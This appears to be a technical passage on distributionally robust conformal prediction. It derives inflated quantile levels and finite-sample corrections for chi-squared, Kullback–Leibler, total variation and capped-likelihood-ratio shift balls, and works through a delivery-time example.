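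Since g is convex and g(0) = 0, g(β₁) ≤ (β₁/β₂) g(β₂) whenever β₁ < β₂, so g(β₁) < g(β₂) if g(β₂) is positive. Therefore g is zero up to some point β₀ and strictly increasing after it. If an event's original probability is below β₀, some distribution in the ball gives it probability zero. In the example with ρ = 1/9, β₀ is 0.1, because h(β, 0) = β/(1−β) equals 1/9 at β = 0.1.

For ρ > 0, g is also continuous, and g(β) < β for every β strictly between 0 and 1. Any positive radius therefore lowers the worst-case coverage at every such level.

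### From coverage to a quantile

A number t lies below the τ-quantile of P exactly when P(S ≤ t) < τ. So t lies below the largest τ-quantile over the ball exactly when some P in the ball has P(S ≤ t) < τ, or equivalently when the smallest coverage over the ball, g(F₀(t)), is below τ. This holds even if no distribution in the ball attains the largest quantile.

Because g is continuous and strictly increasing where it is positive, g(F₀(t)) < τ exactly when F₀(t) < g⁻¹(τ), or equivalently when t lies below the g⁻¹(τ)-quantile of P₀. The same numbers therefore lie below this quantile and the worst-case τ-quantile, so the two are equal.

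The threshold is therefore the smallest safe one. At any lower t, g(F₀(t)) is below the target, and the ball contains the two-constant distribution for that t, under which coverage is below the target.

### When the calibration scores run out

The case F₀(t) = 1 needs separate treatment because P₀ then has no mass above t, so the kernel cannot redraw a score there. If the generator is coercive, no distribution in the ball puts mass where P₀ has none, so coverage stays at 1. The first version of *Robust Validation* assumed a coercive generator throughout this proof, and a later revision dropped the assumption.

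Without it, probability can move above every calibration score. The revised proof maps all such scores to t+1. If c is the limit of f(u)/u as u grows, moving a share 1−z of the probability there gives a divergence of f(z) + (1−z)c, so g(1) is the smallest z that keeps the divergence at most ρ. For total variation, with f(t) = ½|t−1| and a radius of at most 1, g(1) = 1−ρ.

The revised theorem has a gap when g(1) is below the target. The threshold should then be infinite, since no finite one is safe, but the definition of g⁻¹ stops at 1, so the formula returns the top of the calibration range. For example, if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a total variation radius of 0.2 and a 90% target, the formula gives a threshold of 1. Moving a fifth of the probability to a score of 100 keeps the distribution in the ball, but the threshold then covers only 80% of cases. The error in the proof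 is the step that infers g(β) ≥ τ from β ≥ g⁻¹(τ), which at β = 1 requires g(1) ≥ τ.

Even here, the formula is right for a smaller ball that leaves out distributions with mass where P₀ has none. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a 2024 survey that shares its title with the 2019 review, calls this the restricted set. Restricting the ball amounts to assuming that new scores never exceed the largest possible old score. This assumption is risky for an absolute error, but harmless for a score that cannot exceed 1, such as 1 minus a probability, if the old scores already reach up to 1.

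### The same number from both derivations

If the failure event {S > t} has P₀-probability 1−β, its largest probability over the ball is 1−g(β). This is at most α exactly when β ≥ g⁻¹(1−α). Jiang and Guan's adjusted level α′ is therefore 1 − g⁻¹(1−α), and both methods give the same inflated level, 1−α′.

Both methods give the same algebra because they solve the same two-variable problem. The dual derivation starts by maximizing over every likelihood ratio L. The kernel argument shows that L needs only two values, a on the failure event and b elsewhere. With p = P₀(failure), the problem is then to maximize pa subject to pa + (1−p)b = 1 and p f(a) + (1−p) f(b) ≤ ρ. Attaching the multipliers η and λ to these two constraints and maximizing over a and b separately gives the 2012 dual expression, term for term.

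For f(t) = t log t, setting h(1−α′, 1−α) equal to ρ gives Jiang and Guan's relation between the two levels directly.

The worst-case distribution also determines the multipliers. If f is differentiable and both ratios are positive, the optimal a and b satisfy f′(a) = (1−η)/λ and f′(b) = −η/λ, so 1/λ = f′(a) − f′(b). In the chi-squared example, a = 2.70 and b = 0.935, which gives λ ≈ 0.283 and η ≈ 0.037. Putting these into the dual expression with p = 0.037 gives a worst-case failure probability of 0.100, the permitted rate. With this λ, worst-case coverage at this threshold would fall by about 0.28 percentage points if the true radius were 0.01 larger than assumed.

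### What makes the level independent of the data

The inflated level does not depend on P₀ because an f-divergence compares probabilities and ignores distances between scores. For example, converting the scores from minutes to hours does not change any f-divergence. To show what happens without this property, Cauchois and colleagues replace the ball with one defined by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another.

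Their argument also starts from the worst-case quantile as the point below which some distribution in the ball has too little coverage, so the user needs the largest probability of {S > t} over the ball. The most efficient way to raise this probability is to move scores from just below t to just above it, starting with the nearest, until the distribution reaches the edge of the ball. The maximum therefore depends on how densely the scores are packed below t.

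Suppose delivery errors are spread evenly from 0 to 10 minutes and the budget lets them move by 0.05 minutes on average. All errors within one minute below t can then cross t, since they make up 10% of the total and travel half a minute on average. This raises misses by 10 percentage points. If the errors are spread evenly from 0 to 20 minutes, the same budget moves the errors within 1.41 minutes, which adds only 7.1 points. Events with the same calibration probability can therefore have different worst cases, so the level can't be computed from the target and radius alone. The user can still find the threshold by searching over t, but has to repeat the search for each data set.

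### Shifts in the cases and shifts in the scores

A bound of ρ on the shift of whole cases (X, Y) also holds for the scores, because the likelihood ratio of a score value is the average of the ratios of all cases with that value, and averaging cannot increase the divergence. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applies the theorem this way, using an assumed bound on the shift of whole system trajectories to bound the shift of the prediction errors.

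The converse is false. Suppose half of the calibration deliveries were in the city and half in the country, with the same distribution of errors in both places, and the company moves to 90% city deliveries. The chi-squared divergence between the old and new cases is 0.64, so the new distribution is far outside a ball of radius 1/9. But the distribution of errors has not changed, so coverage is unaffected.

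Coverage is the probability that S ≤ q, which depends only on the score distribution, so the weaker condition is enough. Cauchois and colleagues aim for coverage under every distribution of cases whose score distribution lies in the ball, however different the cases themselves may be. *When Environments Shift* (2026) puts the ball directly on the score distribution. Ai and Ren describe the 2020 method as assuming a bound on the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, which is sufficient but stronger than the theorem requires.

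The stronger assumption would not lower the threshold. Under the worst-case score distribution, scores above the threshold have likelihood ratio a and all others have ratio b. Reweighting each case by the ratio for its score gives a new distribution of cases with the same coverage. Its divergence from the original distribution of cases equals the divergence of the worst-case score distribution from the original score distribution. The ball of cases therefore contains a shift as harmful as any in the ball of scores, so both require the same inflated level.

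A bound on the cases does have the practical advantage of applying to every model. A bound on the scores applies only to one model and one score function, so a user who refits the model needs a new bound. In the delivery example, a model that predicts city deliveries much better than country ones would have a different error distribution after the company's move.

The proof uses only the probabilities on each side of the threshold, so the even weaker condition h(β, z) ≤ ρ would be enough, where z is the coverage on test data. But the user cannot assume this condition at the outset, because it restricts the coverage they want to guarantee.

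### Computing the inflated level

By definition, g⁻¹(τ) involves two unknowns, β and z. Cauchois and colleagues remove one of them. For a fixed β ≥ τ, h(β, z) is smallest at z = β and does not increase as z rises toward β, so among all z ≤ τ the best choice is z = τ. Hence

g⁻¹(τ) = the largest β in [τ, 1] with h(β, τ) ≤ ρ.

As β rises from τ, h(β, τ) starts at zero and never decreases, because it is convex in β and has its minimum at β = τ. Bisection therefore finds the answer:

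1. Start with the interval from τ to 1.
2. Compute h at the midpoint.
3. If it is at most ρ, keep the upper half of the interval. Otherwise keep the lower half.
4. Repeat until the interval is as short as needed, and return its lower end.

For a generator that is not coercive, the user should first check whether h(1, τ) is below ρ. If it is, no finite threshold is safe.

With τ = 0.9, ρ = 1/9 and f(t) = (t−1)², the search begins as follows.

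| Interval | Midpoint β | h(β, 0.9) | Next interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.053 | upper half |
| 0.95 to 1 | 0.975 | 0.231 | lower half |
| 0.95 to 0.975 | 0.9625 | 0.108 | upper half |
| 0.9625 to 0.975 | 0.96875 | 0.156 | lower half |
| 0.9625 to 0.96875 | 0.965625 | 0.130 | lower half |

After 17 steps the interval is shorter than one millionth, and β ≈ 0.96296. The user reads the threshold at the 96.3% point of the calibration distribution instead of the 90% point. (With a finite calibration sample, the level needs a small further adjustment.)

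The bisection needs only the generator f, whereas the general dual formula requires the conjugate of f and a supremum over two multipliers. *Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programming with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2020), which takes the adjusted level from the operations research literature, calls the dual equations "not very straightforward" and uses a generator with a closed form instead.

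The function g also gives the worst-case coverage if the user has misjudged the radius. With the threshold at the 96.3% point, coverage is 96.3% if nothing has shifted, which is above the target because the threshold allows for shift. The courier shift is the worst case for a different threshold. Here it doubles the 3.7% miss rate, so coverage is 92.6%. If the true chi-squared divergence is 2/9, twice the assumed radius, coverage may fall below the target, but never below g(0.963) computed with ρ = 2/9, which is 87.4%.

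## The inflated level for chi-squared, Kullback–Leibler and total variation balls

The 2020 theorem reduces choosing a threshold to solving for one number, the inflated level β. For a target level τ = 1−α, β is the largest number between τ and 1 with h(β, τ) ≤ ρ, where h is the two-outcome divergence used to define the worst-case coverage function g. Once the user substitutes a particular generator into h, β has a closed formula for the chi-squared and total variation balls and can be found by a short numerical search for the Kullback–Leibler ball.

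### Chi-squared divergence

With f(t) = (t−1)², the two terms of h share a numerator:

h(β, z) = (z−β)²/β + (z−β)²/(1−β) = (z−β)²/(β(1−β)).

The smallest z that keeps this at or below ρ is

g(β) = β − √(ρβ(1−β)),

cut off at 0 when the expression is negative, which happens for β below ρ/(1+ρ). The quantity √(β(1−β)) is the standard deviation of an indicator that equals 1 with probability β. At an ordinary 90% threshold it is 0.3, so a ball of radius 0.05 allows a loss of 0.3 × √0.05, or 6.7 percentage points of coverage.

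To invert g, set g(β) = τ, square and collect the powers of β:

(1+ρ)β² − (2τ+ρ)β + τ² = 0.

One root lies below τ and belongs to a shift that raises coverage up to τ. The root above τ is the inflated level:

β = [2τ + ρ + √(ρ² + 4ρτ(1−τ))] / (2(1+ρ)).

For τ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.05, the square root is √(0.0025 + 0.018) = 0.1432, and β = 1.9932/2.1 = 0.949. Wei (2020), in *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods*, lists the operations researchers' formula for the adjusted risk level α′, and 1 − α′ equals this β.

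The mislabeled closed formula of Cauchois and colleagues is g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1−β)). Its factor of 2 is correct for ½(t−1)², which halves h and so has the same effect as doubling the radius. A user who measures a radius of 0.05 with (t−1)² and uses the printed formula gets a level of 0.961 instead of 0.949, so the sets are larger than necessary but still reach the target coverage. A user who measures a radius of 0.05 with ½(t−1)² and drops the 2 gets 0.949 when the ball requires 0.961, and coverage can then fall to 88%.

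### Kullback–Leibler divergence

With f(t) = t log t,

h(β, τ) = τ log(τ/β) + α log(α/(1−β)).

The unknown β appears in two logarithms with different weights, so the equation h(β, τ) = ρ has no closed-form solution. Bisection between τ and 1 solves it, as does the equivalent search over x from the duality argument. For τ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.05, the solution is β = 0.969. The second term of h is then 0.116, because the miss rate rises from 3.1% to 10%. The first term is −0.066, which is negative because the covered scores become less likely.

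Without any adjustment, β = 0.9 and the worst-case coverage is the smallest z with h(0.9, z) ≤ ρ. For ρ = 0.05 this is 0.793, four percentage points lower than under the chi-squared ball of the same radius.

The Kullback–Leibler ball requires at least as high a level as the chi-squared ball of equal radius, because it contains the chi-squared ball. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of log L under P, where L is the likelihood ratio. By Jensen's inequality, this is at most log E_P[L]. Since E_P[L] = E₀[L²] = 1+χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most log(1+χ²), which is at most χ².

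### Total variation distance

With f(t) = ½|t−1|, each term of h equals ½|z−β|, so h(β, z) = |z−β| and g(β) = β − ρ. The inflated level is

β = 1 − α + ρ,

provided that ρ is at most α. The formula also follows directly from the definition of total variation, since no event, coverage included, can lose more than ρ of its probability. Wei lists α′ = α − d/2 for a ball of radius d, which is the same result for the generator |t−1|.

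Because the correction is additive, it combines easily with other kinds of shift. *When Environments Shift* describes the Lévy–Prokhorov ball, in which a share ρ of the probability can move anywhere and every other score can move by at most ε. If a threshold q covers a share F₀(q) of the old scores, then q + ε covers at least F₀(q) − ρ of the new ones. Adding ε to the (1−α+ρ) quantile of the old scores therefore gives a threshold that covers at least 1−α of the new scores.

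### Equal radii and unequal shifts

The table gives the inflated level and the worst coverage that an unadjusted 90% threshold can have, for α = 0.1.

| Ball | Inflated level, ρ = 0.05 | Unadjusted coverage, ρ = 0.05 | Inflated level, ρ = 0.1 | Unadjusted coverage, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, (t−1)² | 0.949 | 0.833 | 0.961 | 0.805 |
| Kullback–Leibler, t log t | 0.969 | 0.793 | 0.983 | 0.743 |
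| Total variation, ½\|t−1\| | 0.950 | 0.850 | 1.000 | 0.800 |

At ρ = 0.05 the chi-squared and total variation levels nearly coincide, but only because the two curves cross at ρ ≈ 0.049. The chi-squared level is higher below that radius and lower above it. At ρ = 0.1 the total variation level is 1, so the threshold must be the maximum of the calibration distribution.

A radius of 0.05 allows a different amount of shift in each divergence, so reading down a column of the table does not show which ball is more conservative. It is fairer to take one shift and compare the radii the balls need to contain it. The courier shift has a chi-squared divergence of 0.111, a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.044 and a total variation distance of 0.1. With these radii, the worst coverage at the old 90% point is 80% in all three balls, because the courier shift already has the worst-case form for that threshold.

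All three balls allow the same change to the worst tenth of errors, but the inflated level is 0.963 for chi-squared, 0.966 for Kullback–Leibler and 1 for total variation. The levels differ because the balls allow different changes to smaller tails. The chi-squared ball can raise the probability of a 3.7% tail to 10%, the Kullback–Leibler ball can do this for a 3.4% tail, and the total variation ball can do it for any tail, however small.

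Protecting against a whole ball requires a higher level than protecting against one known shift. As a second example, suppose the scores follow a standard normal distribution and their mean rises by 0.3 standard deviations. The new 90% point is the 94.3% point of the old distribution, so a user who knew the form of the shift would use a level of 0.943. The shift has a chi-squared divergence of 0.094 and a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.045, and the balls with those radii require levels of 0.960 and 0.966. Its total variation distance is 0.119, which is more than α, so no finite threshold guarantees 90% coverage over the whole total variation ball.

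The same radius also has a larger relative effect at a stricter coverage target. For α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.05, the inflated levels are 0.981 for chi-squared, 0.992 for Kullback–Leibler and 1 for total variation. The chi-squared correction cuts the permitted miss rate by about half at α = 0.1 and by more than 60% at α = 0.05.

### Small radii

When ρ is small, all smooth generators lead to the same formula up to a constant. Suppose that f has a positive second derivative f″(1). If β is close to τ, the ratios τ/β and α/(1−β) are both close to 1, and f(1+u) is approximately f′(1)u + ½f″(1)u². The linear terms cancel because the two ratios average to 1 under P₀. The quadratic terms give

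h(β, τ) ≈ ½f″(1) · (β−τ)²/(β(1−β)).

Setting this equal to ρ and replacing β(1−β) by τ(1−τ) yields

β − τ ≈ √(2ρτ(1−τ)/f″(1)).

Here f″(1) is 2 for (t−1)² and 1 for both t log t and ½(t−1)².

In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) prove a more general version for the worst-case average of any loss. For smooth generators, the average rises by about √(2ρ·Variance/f″(1)). The loss in conformal prediction is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, so its variance is τ(1−τ), which gives the formula above. For total variation, they find that the increase is proportional to both the radius and the range of the loss. That range is 1 for a miss indicator, which matches the plain addition of ρ.

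The approximation is good only when ρ is much smaller than α. At τ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.001, it gives an increase of 0.0095 for chi-squared, and the exact increase is 0.0091. For Kullback–Leibler, it gives 0.0134, and the exact increase is 0.0129. At ρ = 0.01, it overstates the increase by about 15% for both. At ρ = 0.05, it gives a chi-squared level of 0.967 instead of 0.949, and a Kullback–Leibler level of 0.995 instead of 0.969.

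The errors go in this direction because the approximation leaves out the decrease in β(1−β) as β moves from τ toward 1. For chi-squared, including the next term of the expansion, −ρ(τ−½), lowers the estimate at ρ = 0.05 to 0.947.

Because of the square root, even a small radius raises the level noticeably. With a chi-squared ball and a 90% target, raising the radius from 0 to 0.01 lifts the level by 2.6 points, to 0.926, and the next 0.01 adds only 0.9 points. Allowing for a barely noticeable shift therefore makes the prediction sets visibly larger, and a user who sets the radius to zero because the shift looks negligible gives up more coverage than they might expect.

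The rule also gives a rough way to convert radii between divergences. Radii are comparable after dividing by f″(1), so a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.05 corresponds to a chi-squared radius of 0.1. The exact levels at those radii are 0.969 and 0.961, much closer than the 0.969 and 0.949 when both radii are 0.05.

### Large radii

For large ρ the levels separate, and the reason lies in how fast f grows. Let t = α/α′ be the factor by which the worst-case distribution multiplies the probability of a miss. Then

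ρ = α · f(t)/t + (1−α′) · f((1−α)/(1−α′)).

The second term approaches f(1−α) as α′ shrinks, so a large radius requires a large f(t)/t. This ratio grows like t for chi-squared, equals log t for Kullback–Leibler, and never exceeds ½ for total variation.

For chi-squared, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a simple bound. The probability of a miss under P is E₀[L·1_A], and its square is at most E₀[L²] · P₀(A), which is (1+χ²) · P₀(A). If the ball has radius ρ and P₀(A) is at most α²/(1+ρ), the miss rate therefore stays at or below α. Hence

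α′ ≥ α²/(1+ρ).

For α = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the bound is 0.005 and the exact value is 0.0085. For ρ = 10, the bound is 0.00091 and the exact value is 0.00098. The permitted miss rate falls only in proportion to 1/ρ.

For Kullback–Leibler, the relation between ρ, α and α′ gives

α′ ≥ α(1−α)^((1−α)/α) · e^(−ρ/α),

and the two sides are nearly equal once α′ is small. For α = 0.1 the right-hand side is 0.0387 · e^(−10ρ), so each additional 0.1 of radius divides the permitted miss rate by about 2.7. At ρ = 0.5 it is 0.00026, and at ρ = 1 it is the 1.8 in a million that Hu and Hong tabulated. A chi-squared ball of radius 1 puts the threshold where about one calibration score in 118 lies above it, whereas the Kullback–Leibler ball puts it where one score in 570,000 does. Few users have enough data to find the Kullback–Leibler threshold.

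Part of this contrast again comes from comparing balls of equal radius. If the mean of normally distributed scores rises by √2 standard deviations, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 1 but the chi-squared divergence is 6.39. The chi-squared ball of radius 6.39 requires a level of 0.9985, which is still much less extreme than the 0.999998 required by the Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 1. The shift itself requires only 0.9965. Anyone who expects shifts of this size and can bound the chi-squared divergence gets much smaller sets by using the chi-squared ball.

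### Generators that allow mass outside the calibration distribution

Total variation is not coercive, because f(t)/t approaches ½, not infinity, as t grows, so the first version of the 2020 theorem did not cover it. Moving a share ρ of the probability to scores that P₀ never produces gives a total variation distance of exactly ρ, the same as moving it anywhere else.

The formula β = 1−α+ρ therefore applies only when ρ ≤ α. For larger ρ, coverage at any finite threshold can fall to 1−ρ or lower, so only the set of all outcomes is valid. A better model or score does not change this, because the argument requires only that scores can exceed the threshold. If the score has a maximum, such as 1 for one minus a probability, the threshold can be set to that maximum, but the set then contains every outcome.

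Ai and Ren require g(1) ≥ 1−α for their guarantee of 1−α coverage. For total variation g(1) = 1−ρ, so the condition is α ≥ ρ. The printed condition, α ≥ ρ/2, is a misprint that fits f(t) = |t−1|. At α = 0.1 it would allow radii up to 0.2, but for radii between 0.1 and 0.2 the inflated level is 1. Because their method adds an extra score at infinity, the prediction sets then contain every outcome, so they still have the required coverage but are useless.

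Total variation is not the only generator of this kind. Let c be the limit of f(t)/t as t grows. The inflated level reaches 1 at the radius

αc + f(1−α),

which is finite whenever c is. Wei lists several common generators, and the table below applies the formula to them for α = 0.1.

| Divergence | Generator | Limit of f(t)/t | Radius at which the level reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | (t−1)² | infinite | none |
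| Kullback–Leibler | t log t | infinite | none |
| J-divergence | (t−1) log t | infinite | none |
| Total variation | ½\|t−1\| | ½ | 0.100 |
| Squared Hellinger | (√t−1)² | 1 | 0.103 |
| Reverse Kullback–Leibler | −log t | 0 | 0.105 |

The reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence is the ordinary one with its arguments swapped, so the average runs over P₀ instead of P. If P puts a share a of its probability where P₀ has none, that share adds nothing to the average of −log L. The divergence comes only from scaling down the rest by a factor of 1−a, which gives −log(1−a). A ball of radius ρ therefore allows P to put up to 1−e^(−ρ) of its probability anywhere, about 4.9% for ρ = 0.05. Once this share exceeds α, only the set of all outcomes is valid.

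Below that point, for α = 0.1, the reverse ball already requires a level of 0.979 at ρ = 0.05 and 0.999 at ρ = 0.1, compared with 0.969 and 0.983 for the ordinary Kullback–Leibler ball. A user who estimates the divergence therefore needs to check the order of the arguments, because at α = 0.1 a bound of 0.2 on the ordinary divergence gives a finite threshold, but the same bound on the reverse divergence does not. The J-divergence is the sum of the two, so a bound on it also bounds the ordinary divergence and keeps the threshold finite at every radius.

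### A cap on the likelihood ratio

Some shifts have a natural limit on how much more common any outcome can become. If the likelihood ratio dP/dP₀ never exceeds a number Γ ≥ 1, the rule that Heinlein and colleagues used for such a limit gives

α′ = α/Γ and β = 1 − α/Γ.

The level is also the lowest safe one, because a distribution stays within the cap if it multiplies the probability of every score above the threshold by Γ and scales the rest down evenly. For α = 0.1, the level is 0.933 when Γ = 1.5 and 0.967 when Γ = 3.

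This case fits the general theory. The generator is 0 for t between 0 and Γ and infinite for larger t, so the condition h(β, τ) ≤ ρ reduces to α/(1−β) ≤ Γ. The generator is coercive, and the size of the ball depends on Γ, not ρ. Gotoh and colleagues call this ball a budgeted uncertainty set and write the cap as 1+ε. Of the sets they compare, this is the one whose worst-case average grows in proportion to the gap between the average cost and the smallest cost. For a miss indicator, this gap is the miss rate, so the worst-case miss rate rises from p to (1+ε)p.

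Ai and Ren describe a related model from the study of hidden confounding, where unrecorded factors affect both the data collection and the outcome. The model keeps the ratio between 1/Γ and Γ. The lower limit has no effect for the usual targets, because the worst-case ratio on covered scores is (1−α)/(1−α/Γ). This is at least 1/Γ whenever α is at most Γ/(Γ+1), and Γ/(Γ+1) is at least one half.

For the courier shift, the largest ratio is 2, so the level is 0.95, lower than the 0.963 of the chi-squared ball. The chi-squared ball also contains the shift that raises the probability of the worst twentieth of errors from 5% to 12%, a ratio of 2.4, which the cap of 2 excludes.

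However, a single extreme ratio breaks the assumption. Ai and Ren consider a pointwise limit sometimes too conservative in practice, because it must allow for the largest ratio anywhere, while an f-divergence limits an average. For example, when the mean of the normal scores above rises by 0.3 standard deviations, the ratio grows without limit in the upper tail, so no finite Γ covers the shift, although its chi-squared divergence is only 0.094.

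A cap on the likelihood ratio is most convincing when it follows from how the data arose. Cholaquidis, Joly and Moreno (2026), in *Conformal robust set estimation*, consider calibration data in which a share η comes from an unknown contaminating source, while the test cases are clean. The calibration distribution then gives every event at least 1−η times its clean probability, so the ratio of clean to calibration probabilities is at most 1/(1−η). Ordinary conformal prediction therefore covers clean cases with probability at least 1 − α/(1−η). With η = 0.05 and α = 0.1, this bound is 89.5%, and raising the level to 0.905 restores the 90% guarantee.

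Contamination of the test cases requires a much larger increase in the level. If the calibration data are clean and a share η of test cases comes from an unknown source, all of those cases may be misses. The overall miss rate can then reach (1−η)p + η, where p is the miss rate on clean cases, so keeping it at or below α requires α′ = (α−η)/(1−η). For η = 0.05 and α = 0.1 the level is 0.947, nearly the 0.95 for a total variation ball of radius 0.05. If η exceeds α, no finite threshold guarantees coverage of 1−α.

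## The finite-sample correction

The inflated level β defines the threshold as a quantile of the calibration distribution P₀, but the user has only n scores drawn from P₀. Using the β-quantile of those scores instead loses a little coverage. Cauchois and colleagues bound this loss and give a correction that removes it. The corrected threshold is the ordinary conformal one with β in place of 1−α, namely the ⌈(n+1)β⌉-th smallest score.

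### Why the plug-in threshold covers too little

The simplest approach treats the n scores as if they were the whole distribution and uses their β-quantile, the ⌈nβ⌉-th smallest score, as the threshold. For a total variation ball of radius 0.05 and a 90% target, β is 0.95, so with n = 1,000 this plug-in threshold is the 950th smallest score.

By the rank argument, on average only 950/1,001 of P₀ (94.91% instead of 95%) lies at or below the 950th smallest score. A shift within the ball can lower coverage by another five points, to 89.91%.

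The shortfall arises because n scores divide the line into n+1 gaps, each holding 1/(n+1) of the probability on average. The plug-in rule assigns no probability to the gap above the largest score.

The plug-in rank ⌈nβ⌉ and the corrected rank ⌈(n+1)β⌉ differ by at most one. They are equal for a small share of sample sizes, about 1−β, because rounding nβ up already covers the extra β.

### From one calibration set to the average

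Let q̂ be the threshold computed from the calibration scores and F₀(q̂) the share of P₀ at or below it. Let ρ* be the true divergence of the test distribution from P₀, which may differ from the radius ρ the user assumed. Let g_ρ be the worst-case coverage function at radius ρ.

Proposition 2 of *Robust Validation* concerns a single calibration set. Given the calibration data, the probability that the prediction set contains the new outcome is at least

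g_ρ*(F₀(q̂)).

Given the calibration scores, q̂ is a fixed number, so this is the worst-case coverage at that threshold. The new score must be independent of the calibration scores, so that knowing them does not change its distribution.

Theorem 1 averages this bound over calibration sets, in three steps.

1. Overall coverage is the average of the coverage given each calibration set, so it is at least the average of g_ρ*(F₀(q̂)).
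2. Since g is convex, Jensen's inequality makes this average at least g_ρ* of the average of F₀(q̂).
3. The average of F₀(q̂) is at least ⌈nβ⌉/(n+1) by the rank argument, with equality if ties have probability zero, and g never decreases.

Coverage is therefore at least

g_ρ*(⌈nβ⌉/(n+1)).

The threshold q̂ is too high for some calibration sets and too low for others. Because g is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the coverage gained from the high thresholds at least offsets the coverage lost from the low ones. If g were concave, the random variation in q̂ would lower average coverage, and the bound would need an extra term to account for it.

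The inequality is nearly tight when n is large. For the chi-squared ball of radius 0.05 and n = 1,000, the average of g(F₀(q̂)) exceeds g of the average by about 0.01 percentage points. For the same ball with 19 calibration cases and the largest score as the threshold, the theorem guarantees 90.1% coverage, while the exact average is 90.7%. For total variation, g is a straight line over the relevant range, so the two sides are practically equal.

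The proof takes the worst case before averaging, so the bound holds even if the test distribution is the worst one in the ball for the particular threshold the user got.

### How much the plug-in rule can lose

Corollary 2.1 turns the theorem into a simple bound for the case where the assumed radius is large enough, ρ* ≤ ρ. A convex function lies above its tangent lines. The tangent to g at β has height 1−α there, and the argument nβ/(n+1) is smaller than β by β/(n+1). So coverage is at least

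1 − α − c/(n+1), with c = β g′(β).

If g has a corner at β, g′(β) is the slope on the left. Without any shift, g(β) = β and c is 0.9 for a 90% target. At radius 0.05, c is 0.95 for total variation, 1.38 for chi-squared and 1.78 for Kullback–Leibler. With 1,000 calibration cases, the largest possible coverage loss is under 0.2 percentage points for all three balls. With 50 cases, it is 1.9 points for total variation, 2.7 for chi-squared and 3.5 for Kullback–Leibler.

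The constant c can be much larger at larger radii. For a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.5, the inflated level is 0.99974, and g is so steep there that c is about 63. With 1,000 cases, the corollary allows a loss of 6.3 points. Theorem 1 gives a less pessimistic figure of 87.3% coverage for the plug-in threshold, which is the largest of the 1,000 scores. Users with a large radius therefore should not skip the correction just because their calibration set looks large.

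### The corrected rank

To recover the full 1−α, Cauchois and colleagues replace α by a slightly smaller error rate,

α_n = 1 − g((1 + 1/n)β),

and compute the plug-in threshold for that rate. Corollary 2.2 states that coverage is then at least 1−α whenever ρ* ≤ ρ.

The formula is more complicated than the procedure it describes. The plug-in rule for α_n uses the level g⁻¹(1−α_n), which is g⁻¹(g((1+1/n)β)). Since g is strictly increasing where it is positive, g⁻¹ undoes g, and the level is simply (1+1/n)β. The threshold is the score with rank

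⌈n(1+1/n)β⌉ = ⌈(n+1)β⌉.

Putting this rank into Theorem 1 gives coverage of at least g(⌈(n+1)β⌉/(n+1)) ≥ g(β) = 1−α. A user therefore doesn't need to compute α_n and only has to find β by a formula or by bisection, multiply it by n+1, round up and take the score with that rank.

The table shows the result for n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05. The guaranteed coverage is the lower bound from Theorem 1 when the true divergence is at most 0.05, or zero in the first row.

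| Ball | Level β | Plug-in rank | Guaranteed coverage | Corrected rank | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.9000 | 900 | 89.91% | 901 | 90.01% |
| Chi-squared, (t−1)² | 0.9491 | 950 | 89.99% | 951 | 90.13% |
| Kullback–Leibler, t log t | 0.9687 | 969 | 89.87% | 970 | 90.06% |
| Total variation, ½\|t−1\| | 0.9500 | 950 | 89.91% | 951 | 90.00% |

The finite-sample correction moves the threshold by one score, whereas allowing for the shift moves it by 50 scores for the chi-squared and total variation balls and by 69 for the Kullback–Leibler ball. The first two balls give the same threshold because their levels differ by less than one rank. If the scores have not shifted, the sets cover 95.0% of new cases on average for these two balls and 96.9% for Kullback–Leibler.

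*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) proves the same lower bound for total variation as a special case of its result for the Lévy–Prokhorov ball. The plug-in threshold covers at least ⌈n(1−α+ρ)⌉/(n+1) − ρ, which is Theorem 1 with g(β) = β − ρ. However, the paper's correction uses the rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α+ρ)⌉ + 1, one more than necessary. The extra one is added to allow for rounding, but rounding up can only help coverage. For n = 1,000 this means using the 952nd score instead of the 951st, which hardly matters, but the effect is larger for small calibration sets.

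### The smallest usable calibration set

The corrected rank must be at most n, or there is no score to read off. This requires (n+1)β ≤ n, or equivalently

n ≥ β/(1−β).

Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) state the same condition in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* as an upper limit of n/(n+1) on the level. At α = 0.1, the condition requires at least 9 calibration cases when there is no shift. At radius 0.05, the minimum is 19 for the chi-squared and total variation balls and 31 for Kullback–Leibler. Doubling the Kullback–Leibler radius to 0.1 raises the minimum to 60.

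In the courier example, the user wanted protection against a chi-squared divergence of up to 1/9 and had 19 past deliveries. The level is 0.963, which requires at least 26 deliveries, so with only 19 the prediction set contains every possible delivery time.

For a smaller calibration set, the threshold must be infinite, so the prediction set contains all outcomes. The printed formula for α_n does not cover this case, because (1+1/n)β is then greater than 1 and g is defined only up to 1. A program that caps the argument at 1 would return the largest calibration score without warning. With 15 calibration cases and the chi-squared ball of radius 0.05, the theorem guarantees only 88.3% coverage for that threshold. Ai and Ren avoid the problem by adding a score at infinity, because the β-quantile of all n+1 scores has rank ⌈(n+1)β⌉ and is infinite exactly when that rank exceeds n.

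The rank used by Aolaritei and colleagues includes an extra one, which increases the number of cases needed for a finite threshold. For total variation with ρ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, their formula requires 39 cases, although 19 suffice.

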